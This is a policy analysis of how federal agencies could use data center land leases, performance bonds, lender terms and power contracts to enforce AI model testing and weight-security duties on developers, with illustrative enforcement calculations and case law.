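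The best evidence that a company can gain leverage after winning a deal comes from Latin American infrastructure. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) studied more than 1,000 contracts under which private companies ran roads, water systems and other services. Governments were tempted to exploit the companies' sunk costs, as Vernon expected. But a company with a contract could also take advantage of the government by insisting on new terms, partly because it knew much more about the business than the regulator did.

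*The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) gives updated figures. The parties had renegotiated 68% of contracts, on average about a year after the award. Companies had started 61% of the renegotiations, governments 26%, and the two sides together the rest. Only about 5% of projects ended in cancellation. Some companies had bid on unprofitable terms, expecting to improve them later. A government that refused to renegotiate would have to hold a new competition, which might not attract more bidders, and governments seldom took that risk. A developer competing for federal land could similarly promise strict safety measures to win the lease and then ask for relief from them.

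The comparison with data centers is imperfect because a city cannot do without its water supply, whereas most customers of a data center live elsewhere. Many of the companies also reopened their contracts so early that they had probably not built much. Their power came from the government's reluctance to start again, so an agency may begin to lose leverage when it announces the winner, well before construction starts.

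### The building as a hostage

One reply to the skeptics is that a government can hold a data center worth billions hostage, as it could the mine in Vernon's account. Williamson (1983) observed in *Credible Commitments* that irreversible, specialized investments make both commitments and threats credible. By that reasoning, a developer's data center is a sign that it means to stay and also gives the government something to threaten.

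How much a customer can take from the owner of an installed asset depends on what the owner could earn from it elsewhere. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs its owner $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can push the rent down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. If there were no second publisher, it could take nearly $3,000 a day.

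The press owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper loses heavily if its press stops and it cannot quickly find another, so the owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and demand more money. Klein and colleagues noted that this is hard to prove in court. A developer that does not want outsiders to test its models can make similar excuses, such as a staff shortage or a need to protect trade secrets.

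Once a data center is built, the government's leverage can be measured as the data center's value where it stands minus what the developer could get from the same assets elsewhere. The building, cooling system and grid connection are worth little anywhere else, but the developer can move the chips, which are its largest expense.

Mines and data centers also differ in what the government wants from the company, and this explains most of the reversal. The government in Vernon's account wanted money, and it could raise the tax and collect the proceeds while the mine kept running. A government that ends a lease because the company refused a model test closes the facility and loses the revenue. The benefit is a lower risk that someone will steal or misuse a model, and it is spread so widely that no agency can count it as income.

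Ideally the developer would give in to the threat, as a mining company gives in to a tax demand, and nothing would have to close. But it will give in only if the threat is credible, meaning that the government would still find the penalty worth imposing when the time came.

### The enforcement condition

A developer that cares only about money will comply if:

d × q × L ≥ c

Here d is the chance that the government detects a breach, and q is the chance that it acts on a detected breach. L is the developer's loss if the government acts, and c is the cost of complying over the same period, minus any benefit to the developer. Protecting models from theft is partly in the developer's own interest, so security may have a lower net cost than testing.

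Construction raises L, as Vernon saw, because the developer has more to lose. But it can lower q, because acting now costs the government jobs, revenue and computing capacity. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose that complying costs $200 million a year and that the agency detects half of all breaches. Before construction, the developer would lose $1 billion if the agency withdrew its offer, and the agency would do so after half of the breaches it detected. The expected loss from a breach is:

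0.5 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $250 million

The developer therefore complies. After construction, ending the lease would cost the developer $10 billion, but the agency would do this only 2% of the time:

0.5 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $100 million

It is now cheaper for the developer to break the promise. The developer could lose ten times as much as before, but the chance that the agency ends the lease, q, has fallen from 50% to 2%. If q were 10%, the expected loss would be $500 million, and construction would have doubled the government's leverage, as Vernon's theory predicts. The developer complies as long as q is at least 4%. An outsider could hardly tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, because the agency would usually do nothing in either case.

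Better inspections would not help much in this example. If the agency detected every breach but ended the lease after only 2% of them, the expected loss would be $200 million, just enough to make the developer comply.

A smaller penalty can work better. Suppose the developer had lodged a performance bond, money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the bond were $1 billion and the agency claimed it after 60% of detected breaches, the expected loss would be:

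0.5 × 0.6 × $1 billion = $300 million

The bond is worth a tenth of what the developer would lose if it lost the lease, but the agency can claim the bond without closing the data center, and the government keeps the money. In this way the bond resembles the tax on Vernon's mine. The developer would gain by cheating only if q fell below 40%.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, found the same weakness in ordinary regulation. Some agencies' only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only for an extraordinary offense, so companies discount the threat. The book recommends that agencies start with persuasion and escalate through warning letters, fines, prosecution and temporary shutdown to loss of the license. This gives them a penalty they can realistically use for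 a modest breach.

Ayres and Braithwaite also discuss how a company may do better by holding out and negotiating than by complying at once, provided that the penalty does not grow while it waits. The developer in the hypothetical federal lease held out in this way. Each delay was too small to justify ending the lease, and the agency had no smaller penalty to impose.

But a power that an agency hardly ever uses may still be effective. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some had enormous powers, such as stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. The data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals. Companies may have obeyed out of fear, or the agencies may have been timid. A record without terminated leases would also leave q, the chance of action after a detected breach, uncertain, because there may have been few breaches to detect.

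### One site, many sites and movable chips

A developer with a single site has the most to lose if its lease is ended. It cannot move its work elsewhere, so it may lose customers and staff along with the building. But because closing the site might destroy the company, officials will find it harder to end the lease, and the company's lenders will have a reason to fight the decision.

Whoever wins a lawsuit over the lease also cannot collect more than the party that signed it owns. Bloomberg Tax reported that newly formed companies often negotiate for data centers, obscuring the true owners. If such a company signs the lease and its parent does not guarantee its promises, a large award of damages may be worth very little. Money deposited in advance avoids this problem.

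A developer with many sites can move work away from any one of them. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) lists this among the ways multinational companies avoid becoming hostages. Suppose that being able to move work reduced the cost of losing one lease from $10 billion to $4 billion. If the agency still acted on 2% of detected breaches, the expected loss would be only $40 million.

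But a company that is still expanding needs further sites and permits. Klein and colleagues observed that businesses rely heavily on the threat of lost future dealings, because contracts cannot cover every contingency and lawsuits are expensive. Suppose the agency would refuse the developer's next site after 40% of detected breaches, and each refusal would cost the developer $1.5 billion. The expected loss would be $300 million, enough to make the developer comply. An agency can refuse an unbuilt site more easily than it can close a running one, because no local budget depends on it yet. This leverage disappears if another state or country offers an equally good site. It also fades when the developer stops expanding because, as Thomas and Worrall explained, neither side has future business to protect in a last round of dealings.

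A tenant that owns its chips and rents only space is the hardest to hold to safety conditions. At IFP's early-2025 prices, leaving 100,000 chips idle for three months would waste about $280 million of capital. If moving them cost another $70 million, eviction would cost the tenant $350 million. Suppose again that complying costs $200 million a year and that the agency detects half of all breaches. Even if the agency evicted the tenant after every breach it detected, the expected loss would be $175 million, so the tenant would still gain by refusing to comply. The tenant could also copy its models to another data center before leaving, so it would still have the models that the government wanted to test.

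These figures assume that the tenant has another site to move to. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that power, cooling, reliability and long-distance data delays restrict where computing can move. If the tenant needed a year to find another site with enough power, eviction would cost it about $1.2 billion. It would then comply if the agency acted on at least a third of detected breaches. The government's leverage over this tenant comes mainly from the shortage of power elsewhere, so that leverage would weaken as other places added power capacity.

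A data center also gives its host government less leverage as it ages. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that new generations of chips, or a shift of demand to other regions, could make a data center obsolete before its owner has repaid the loans. An owner with outdated chips has less to lose from eviction. But it also has to buy new chips and choose where to put them, which may give a government another chance to set conditions.

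A tenant that moves abroad may still be within the US government's reach if an American company operates the data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. That share is a rough estimate, because the data come from public reports, include planned projects and identify no operator for 36% of the value. The US government can claim legal authority over these American operators, and could require them to keep records on their tenants or enforce rules against them. Legal authority is weaker than control, since the host country may make a competing claim. But it depends on the operator's nationality, so the government keeps it even if the tenant leaves the site.

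### Other reasons a promise may fail

A developer may ignore a safety obligation for reasons unrelated to the data center having been built. The agency's leverage has weakened if it knowingly tolerates a clear breach that it would have punished before the data center opened. If the agency would have missed the breach at any stage, the problem is its monitoring. If it has also stopped enforcing the same obligation at unbuilt sites, government policy has changed.

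The local agreements that the Federation of American Scientists collected cover matters like taxes, water, noise and jobs, which are easier to check than the behavior of an AI model. Even so, some provide for little monitoring. El Paso may inspect its data center once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, may complain about noise only once every two years. Such terms keep d low from the first day, and a larger penalty would only partly make up for a low d.

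Other duties were vague from the start. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer promised to cooperate on road and traffic issues in a "commercially reasonable manner". In Pima County, Arizona, the agreement listed financial contributions as projections and left the payments to the developer's sole discretion. A developer can meet duties like these by doing almost nothing, which makes c close to zero. The enforcement condition is then easy to satisfy, but the government gets little from the promise.

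A change of policy can release a developer from its promises or threaten one that has kept them. Revoking Biden's order would have released developers if agencies had also dropped the order's terms from signed leases. Between March and July 2026, the Interior Department paid offshore wind developers roughly $2.7 billion to give up nine lease areas, according to Latitude Media. One company's lease allowed cancellation only after work had been suspended for five years, and no suspension had begun. Seven states have sued, arguing that the payments were illegal.

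Tony Irish, a former Interior Department solicitor, warned that a later administration could treat a data center in the same way. The law on offshore leases sets a formula for compensation, but the Energy Department's data center leases have no equivalent. The buyouts are weak evidence that an agency would close a running data center it valued, because the wind developers had not yet built on the areas they gave up and the government wanted the projects gone. But they show that a lessee can lose its lease without breaching it. That risk does not help enforce a safety obligation, because a developer that expects to lose its lease whether or not it complies saves money by not complying. In the enforcement condition, q must therefore be the amount by which a breach raises the chance of a penalty.

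## Land leases: length, termination and changing the obligations

An agency that leases land to a data center remains its landlord for decades, while a permit office has little left to do once the data center opens. The agency's powers as landlord come partly from the lease and partly from the statute that authorizes the lease. How much they help it enforce a safety obligation depends largely on which powers it gave up to get the data center built.

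### What a landlord keeps after signing

Rent in a long lease usually rises by a formula or after periodic reviews. The U.S. Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026), a request for lease proposals at three Alaskan bases, left bidders to suggest how the rent should rise with the market. An agency could offer a discount to lessees that honor their safety obligations, but bare land is cheap. If 1,384 acres of desert were worth an illustrative $10,000 an acre and rented for 6% of that a year, the rent would be about $830,000 a year. Losing a discount on that rent would matter little to a developer that could save $200 million a year by breaking its promise, as in the earlier examples.

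Landlords can usually inspect leased property. A General Services Administration (GSA) lease form lets the landlord enter "at all reasonable hours". The sample lease in the U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Mineral Processing Facilities* (2026) also provides for security inspections. These inspections help an agency check physical security, but the lease needs a separate clause for testing models.

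If the lessee breaks a term, the landlord normally gives notice and time to fix the problem. If the lessee doesn't fix it in that time, the lessee is in default, and the landlord can sue for damages or end the lease. The Army's sample lease also lets either party end it early.

An agency that is the landlord can also enforce safety conditions by withholding consent. A lessee commonly needs the landlord's signature to alter a building, borrow against the lease or transfer the lease to a buyer. Data center owners do these things often, because they refit buildings for new chips and refinance their loans. Withholding a signature does not shut anything down, so an agency is more likely to do that than to end the lease. However, many commercial leases forbid the landlord to refuse consent unreasonably, so an agency would want the lease to list an uncorrected safety breach as a reasonable ground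 for refusal.

Under ordinary property law, buildings go to the landlord when a lease expires, unless the lease provides otherwise. Under the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers*, the lessee owns the data center and must restore the land before the lease ends. A lessee that wants to stay therefore has a strong reason to please the Army in the last few years, because it would have to pay for demolition if the Army refused to extend the lease. But the threat to end the lease early weakens over the same years, since a lessee with one year left would lose only one year's use of the site.

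### Three sets of leasing rules

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, allows the military departments to lease out land they do not currently need. Under section 2667, a lease "may not be for more than five years" and "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time". The secretary can allow a longer lease, or leave out the power to revoke, by determining that doing so "will promote the national defense or be in the public interest".

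The two waivers are separate, so a secretary could grant a 50-year lease and still keep the power to revoke it. Nothing in the section appears to prevent the secretary from giving up the general power to revoke but keeping a narrower one for listed safety breaches.

The secretary may also lease on any terms he or she considers good for national defense or the public interest, which is broad enough to cover protecting model weights at the site. The lessee must pay at least fair market value in cash or in kind, and payment in kind can include services related to activities on the leased land. An agency might therefore accept access for government testers as part of the rent. A lessee that refused access would then be behind on its rent, a kind of breach that property officials routinely handle. This reading of the statute is untested, and someone would have to put a price on the access.

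The Energy Department can lease land under a different law, section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act. It covers property that the department does not currently need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring, such as an old uranium plant. A lease may last up to ten years, but the secretary can include an option to renew for longer after finding that this serves national security or the public interest. The section does not require leases to be revocable at any time, so the department has only the termination rights it writes into the lease. The department can also lease land under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets no ten-year limit.

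The renewal option could give the department useful leverage if the lessee can renew only after meeting its safety obligations. The department could then decide in the tenth year whether to renew, without having to end the lease early. A lender will want the lessee to be able to renew simply by sending a letter, but then the ten-year limit would have little effect.

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management leases public land under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976. Its regulations reserve leases for projects that need large investments, and match the length of each lease to the time needed to recover the investment. The act requires each lease to let the department suspend or revoke it, after notice and a hearing, if the leaseholder violates any of its terms. The violation must have happened on the leased land and in connection with the rights that the lease granted.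 If an AI developer refused at its San Francisco office to let testers see a model, its lawyers could argue that the refusal met neither condition.

The Interior Department can use suspension as a penalty short of ending the lease. It must lift the suspension once the lessee has corrected the violation. At IFP's early-2025 prices, a month's suspension would waste about $94 million of capital at a data center with 100,000 chips, but the lessee would keep its building.

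### Why lenders want long leases that are hard to end

Data center owners borrow much of what they spend, and lenders want the lease to outlast the loan. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 7% interest for a building and power plant. Annual payments would be about $244 million if it had to repay the loan within a five-year lease, but about $94 million if it could repay over 20 years.

A power to revoke the lease worries lenders even if the government is unlikely to use it. If the chance of revocation were 2% in any year, the chance over a 20-year loan would be:

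1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The government owns the land, so the lender's security is the lease and whatever stands on the site. Federal leases allow for this kind of borrowing. The VA's 2017 lease for housing in Los Angeles, for example, has terms for "leasehold mortgages", which are loans secured on a lease.

Lenders also ask for a cure right, meaning a right to fix the lessee's breach before the landlord can end the lease. In a port's lease collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Leasehold Mortgages Clause in Contracts*, the lender has 30 days to fix most breaches. If it needs longer because it does not control the property, the lease is not in default as long as the lender promptly sets about taking possession. That may involve a lawsuit lasting months or years, and the port cannot end the lease in the meantime. The Air Force told bidders in Alaska that its lease included both lender protections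 and government termination rights, so that lease will need some similar way to reconcile them.

A lender can easily pay a lessee's overdue rent or repair a broken fence, but it can't remedy the lessee's refusal to let testers examine a model, because it doesn't have the model. Lenders commonly ask landlords to excuse breaches that only the original lessee could cure, and to offer a new lease if the old one ends. With these terms, the lender could take over the site and sell the lease to another company, leaving the agency with no remedy for the refusal. The agency can limit the damage by excusing only the past breach and making the duty binding on every later lessee.

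Lenders may also help to enforce the lease. Loan agreements usually treat a default under the lease as a default on the loan, so a bank that receives a copy of the agency's notice has a reason to press the borrower to comply. That pressure does little good if a tenant refuses to comply and the borrower has no contractual right to compel it.

### The federal projects of 2026

The Army first offered land at four installations for 50 years, for rent in cash or in kind (DefenseScoop, *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*). In March it chose two companies for exclusive negotiations (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Carlyle, an investment firm, is negotiating for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds of KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway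 Proving Ground, Utah. The Army hoped the Fort Bliss site would begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway site in 2029.

The Army said at the time that the deals were "not yet final". *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times, has since described the Fort Bliss land as leased to Carlyle, without giving the terms.

Accounts differ on what the Army will get. *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese news article by 李 that cites the Financial Times, says each project would cost about $2 billion and the Army would receive computing capacity in exchange for land. Section 2667 bars a lease from committing the department to pay more than $500,000 a year, so the Army would find it hard to buy much capacity through the lease itself. The capacity would have to count as rent in kind or come under a separate contract. Either way, the Army would lose computing power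 by closing the data center. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers five bases in other states, describes facilities mainly for commercial use, with no requirement or guarantee that the Air Force will use them.

On November 19 the Army offered land at nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which were also in the first round. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reported that these leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and that bids are due by January 18, 2027. The Army will consider a power plant alone or a plant with a data center, but not a data center alone. The plant must be able to restore the base's electricity within an hour of a blackout and keep it on for at least 14 days. The Army would therefore put its own emergency power at risk by ending such a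 lease, although it could reduce the risk by leasing the plant and the data center separately.

The new leases last 25 years, half as long as those in the first round. They would still cover about six generations of chips if owners replace them every four years.

The Energy Department's projects are larger. In July it selected Brookfield, an investment firm, for a $100 billion complex at its former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The data center would use 1.8 gigawatts, and NextEra Energy would own the power plant that serves it. The department expects construction to finish in 2031 and its cleanup of the site to last until 2065, so it would work beside its tenant for decades. The project resembles SB Energy's campus at the Portsmouth plant in Piketon, Ohio, which the department announced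 in March.

At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, at first from natural gas and later from advanced reactors.

A phased lease releases land in stages, which can turn a one-off grant into a series of decisions. How much leverage the agency gains depends on whether it may refuse a later stage because of a safety breach, or must release it once the lessee has met a construction target. Suppose a lease has four phases and each one still to come is worth $600 million to the developer. Complying costs $200 million a year. The agency detects half of all breaches and withholds all the remaining phases after 40% of those it detects.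 The expected loss from a breach is then:

| Phases still to come | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 × $1.8 billion = $360 million |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × $1.2 billion = $240 million |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × $600 million = $120 million |
| 0 | $0 |

The developer complies until only one phase remains, then finds it cheaper to stop complying. Imperial Oil's six-stage tar sands project gave the company the same protection and had the same weakness near the end. An agency could keep the largest or best-powered parcel for last, but the developer would then wait longer for what it most wants and might bid less.

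### No sign of duties concerning AI models

The published summaries of these solicitations and the press reports on the projects mention no duty to let the government test an AI model, report on its behavior or restrict its use. Full leases contain terms that summaries leave out, and negotiators may add more. But a testing requirement would affect who was willing to bid, so an agency planning one would have good reason to advertise it.

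Security is a partial exception, since bidders in the Army's first round had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. In the November round, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), the Army prefers isolated campuses built to the intelligence agencies' standard for Top Secret work. Building to that standard would make model weights harder to steal, whatever the Army's reason for preferring it. But a lessee could satisfy this preference without promising anything about the models inside.

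The agencies' stated aims help explain the gap. The objectives of the U.S. Army's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026), a June offer of land for power plants, are to "maximize the financial return" and secure reliable power for the bases. The Army Corps of Engineers, which negotiates the data center leases, has expertise in land, construction and environmental review. Executive Order 14141 would have instructed the agencies to include the missing terms, but no current order does.

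The choice of lessees matters as much. Carlyle, CyrusOne, Brookfield, Amentum and SB Energy are investors, builders and operators, and none is a leading AI developer. Even if all five leases strictly required lessees to submit their models for evaluation, these companies would have no models to submit.

### Duties that have to last 25 years

An agency that wanted safety terms would have to write them for models that no one can yet describe. The simplest approach is to fix the standard at signing. Lenders like this because they can estimate the cost, but the standard becomes outdated. Suppose a lease covers any model trained with at least as much computation as $100 million would buy in 2026. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, that amount would cost about $98,000 by the end of a 25-year lease. The duty would then cover many ordinary models and might still miss a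 dangerous one trained by a more efficient method.

Names in a lease go out of date even faster. A lease signed in January 2025 that gave testing rights to the AI Safety Institute would have been out of date within six months, because the institute was given a new name and a different mission. A clause that covers successor bodies solves the problem of the new name but not of the changed mission.

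The Army's power-plant offer requires lessees to comply with all applicable laws "as they may be amended from time to time". This saves the agency from having to predict the law, but it adds no obligation where there is no law. The federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, so a lessee could ignore it and still meet this requirement. Obligations that change with outside rules can also become weaker. If a lease only required the lessee to follow whatever security guidelines an agency had in force, a later administration could release the lessee by withdrawing them.

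The Defense Department has had trouble with purchasing contracts that rely on changing standards. Its usual cybersecurity clause required contractors to follow whichever version of a NIST security standard was in force when the department asked for bids, so new contracts would adopt each update automatically. When NIST was about to publish a new version in May 2024, the department told its officials to keep using the old one to give industry time to adapt.

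A reopener clause makes that decision explicit by letting one party revise stated obligations during the life of a lease or license. Federal hydropower licenses, which commonly last 30 to 50 years, offer a precedent. The regulator generally cannot alter a license without the owner's agreement, so it includes a standard article in which the owner agrees in advance that the regulator may order reasonable changes to protect fish and wildlife, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Because this power covers a named subject and exists from the first day, the owner and its bank can plan for it before construction.

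An unlimited reopener would recreate the problem Vernon described, because an agency could keep adding duties after the data center was built. The clause therefore has to limit what the agency can change, how often and at what cost.

Flow-down clauses also have a precedent in defense purchasing. The same cybersecurity clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass that duty on to subcontractors that handle the protected information. A data center may need a longer chain, in which the lessee binds an operator, the operator binds a cloud company, and the cloud company binds the developer. If any of these contracts omits the duty, the developer is not bound by it.

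An invented clause for a 25-year lease shows how these parts might work together:

> The Lessee shall ensure that anyone who trains or runs a Covered Model on the Premises protects its weights to the Current Standard and, within 30 days of a written request, gives the Evaluator enough access to test the model. The Current Standard is the one in Annex A. Once every three years, the Lessor may replace it with a standard that a federal agency has published for general use, if the new standard is at least as strict. If the change would cost the Lessee more than $20 million a year, the Lessee may ask an independent expert to set a slower timetable. The Lessee shall include these duties in every sublease and computing contract that covers a Covered Model, and shall give the Lessor a direct right to enforce them. While a breach continues, the Lessor may withhold consent to new phases, transfers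 and tenants.

Without the words "trains or runs", a developer could avoid the clause by training a model elsewhere and using the site only to serve customers. Even with them, the clause would not cover the developer's most capable model if the developer moved it to another data center. Extending the duty to all of a developer's models would close that gap, but few developers would accept it for one site, and an agency would find it harder to justify as a condition on the use of land.

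The definition of "Covered Model" needs to be able to change, for the same reasons that a fixed computing threshold fails. The lease could adopt whatever list of frontier models the government maintains at the time. But the current list depends on a classified process, and a lessee can hardly pass a duty on to tenants if it isn't allowed to know which models the duty covers.

The agency can replace the standard only with one published for general use, so it can't invent a rule to put pressure on a single lessee. The new standard must also be no less strict, so a later administration can't weaken the duty by adopting a laxer one. That administration could still amend the lease with the lessee's consent, or never ask for a test. The $20 million threshold is a little under 2% of the yearly capital cost of 100,000 chips at IFP's prices. A lender could accept a threshold of that size, although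 experts may disagree about which costs a new standard has caused.

"Enough access" is the weakest phrase, because a developer might offer testers a public version of the model and call it enough. Annex A would have to specify which version testers get, how long the test lasts and whether testers may switch off the model's safeguards, and those details would need updating too.

The direct right of enforcement is there because the lessee may not want to sue its best customer. An agency can also contract with a large tenant directly. A large developer that rents space from the lessee will usually want the agency, as landowner, to promise that it can stay if the lessee loses the lease. In return, the agency can ask the developer to sign the safety obligations itself, so that enforcement no longer depends on the companies in between. But the agency can then no longer threaten the developer by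 ending the lessee's lease, so the direct contract needs its own penalty.

### What the government may owe

An agency owes nothing for ending a lease over a breach that the lease lists as grounds for termination. But a court may later disagree that the breach happened. Suppose the agency's lawyers see a 30% chance of losing and expect damages of $3 billion if they do. The expected cost is $900 million, which is a lot to risk over one refused test. A permanent federal fund for court judgments pays many such awards, so the loss may not come out of the agency's own budget, but the official who ended the lease would still have to explain the loss to Congress.

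The leading case on changing the terms is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During a banking crisis in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions and investors to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left many of the buyers with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three institutions in the case. The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that Congress could change the rules, but that the government was liable for breach of contract because it had promised to bear the cost of such a change.

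Damages are hard to predict. The surviving institution, Glendale Federal, won $909 million at trial in 1999. An appeals court threw out that award, and Glendale eventually received about $381 million.

Courts generally don't hold the government liable under its contracts for the effects of laws that apply to the public at large. A new statute that required every frontier developer to submit to testing would probably cost the government nothing under its leases, unless it had promised to cover the cost of such a change. A rule aimed at escaping its own bargain with a few lessees would carry a much higher risk of liability. Winstar does not stop an agency from tightening safety obligations where the lease allows it, because a reopener clause puts the risk of change on the lessee.

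The wording has to be exact. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina that were subject to existing law and to future regulations under certain named statutes. In 1990 Congress passed a new statute that delayed their plans. The Supreme Court held that the companies had not accepted the risk of a new statute, and the government had to return the money. The Army's phrase, laws "as they may be amended," is broader than the terms in that case, but a lessee could still argue that an entirely new AI law is not an amendment. Adding "and any law enacted later" would remove the doubt.

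The Fifth Amendment also limits the government, which must pay just compensation when it takes private property. A lease is property, and two Supreme Court cases from 1973 show why the power to revoke it is valuable. In *Almota Farmers Elevator v. United States*, the government took a site that a grain company had leased from a railroad. It had to pay for the company's buildings based on their useful life, taking into account the likelihood that the railroad would have renewed the lease. In *United States v. Fuller*, a ranch was worth more because its owners held revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. When the government took the ranch, it did not have to pay for that extra value.

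A military lessee's position is closer to the ranchers' if the lease keeps the power to revoke, and closer to the grain company's if the secretary waives it. Waiving it could therefore add billions of dollars to the cost of ending the lease later. An agency that wants safety obligations has its best opportunity to get them just before it signs the waiver.

Local governments have less freedom to attach conditions to building permits than a federal agency has when it leases its own land. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a government demands property in exchange for a permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A city could ask a data center to pay for a wider road, but it would struggle to connect a demand for model weights to traffic, noise or water. A federal agency leasing its land acts more like an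 ordinary landowner, and companies that dislike its terms can build elsewhere.

Model weights may be property, as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected when regulators used and disclosed its pesticide test data. The Supreme Court found no taking of data that Monsanto had submitted knowing this might happen, because the company had accepted that condition in exchange for permission to sell its products. Monsanto could have a claim for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. A developer that signs a lease with a testing clause is in much the same position as Monsanto was with data submitted outside those years. If the lease never mentioned the weights and the agency asks for them only after the data center is running, the developer has a much stronger case for refusing or for being paid.

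## Electricity contracts and grid connections

A data center usually buys its electricity from a company that has no part in the land lease. Losing power would idle all its chips, so the threat of withholding electricity could be a powerful way to enforce safety conditions for as long as the data center operates. However, the organizations that control the supply seldom want to impose such conditions, and the law limits the grounds on which they can withhold power.

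### Permission to connect and the supply that follows

Permission to connect to the grid is mostly granted once. The utility or the regional grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the new demand, the developer pays for the study and often for upgrades, and the utility switches on the connection. After that, the developer needs no further approval to keep using the capacity. It still depends on others for the electricity supply, the price, its priority in a shortage and the terms of the next contract.

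Data center developers badly want grid connections. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that data centers made up almost 90% of the state's queue of large customers. The requests total about five times the Texas grid's record peak demand, though many are speculative.

The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, used this demand in August. He ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue and warned that the state could deny access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on communities (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Water use and community effects have little to do with running a grid, so the threat is a precedent for attaching other kinds of conditions to a connection, though it was aimed at projects still waiting to connect.

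A running data center may have to rejoin the grid connection queue when it replaces its chips. IFP put the peak power of Nvidia's B200 chip at 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. An owner who replaced each H100 with a B200 would need about 43% more power if cooling grew in proportion. If the existing connection could not carry that, the owner would need a larger one, which would give the government another chance to set conditions.

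### What large customers agree to pay

Since July 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers power in much of the state, has had a separate tariff for new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. A tariff is a published set of prices and terms for all customers of a given kind. This one includes a take-or-pay term. For up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period, the customer must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less. The customer must also prove that it can afford the commitment, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project or cannot meet its obligations.

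Suppose a data center reserves 1,000 megawatts at an illustrative delivery charge of $10 per kilowatt per month. The minimum bill is:

0.85 × 1,000,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $102 million a year

If the exit fee were three years of minimum payments, leaving would cost $306 million.

These terms protect other customers from paying for lines that a data center no longer needs. They don't give the utility the right to disconnect a developer over a safety breach, but they could make that penalty easier to impose. Officials hesitate to close a data center partly because households might have to pay for the unused lines. If the contract treated a shutdown for a safety breach as the customer's decision to leave, the exit fee would cover some of that cost. This would raise two terms in the enforcement condition, the developer's loss and the chance that the government acts. No power contract is publicly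 known to include such a clause.

Other contracts, known as interruptible service, offer customers a discount or an earlier connection if they accept curtailment, a temporary cut in their electricity use, when supplies are short. Mondaq's *FERC mandates new transmission services to accommodate data centers* describes a version for data centers beside power plants in PJM, the grid region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. The customer pays for transmission as needed, and PJM does not have to serve it when the grid has no spare capacity. A government could, in principle, give higher priority to developers that honor their safety obligations.

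### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, covers new or expanded connections at sites that need at least 75 megawatts. It gives officials powers over data centers that are already running. Utilities must be able to cut off most large customers connected after 2025 when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. If a data center has backup generators that can meet at least half its needs, the grid operator can order it to run them or reduce its demand. The law also counts a company that takes over from the original customer as a large customer, so the rules would still apply if the data center were sold.

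None of these powers could easily support a safety obligation. The law requires the state's Public Utility Commission to write connection standards that support business development, limit the risk of unused infrastructure and keep the grid reliable. Testing AI models serves none of those purposes. The law also allows city-owned utilities and cooperatives to impose further "electric service requirements" on large customers, but a requirement to admit model testers would be hard to fit under that phrase.

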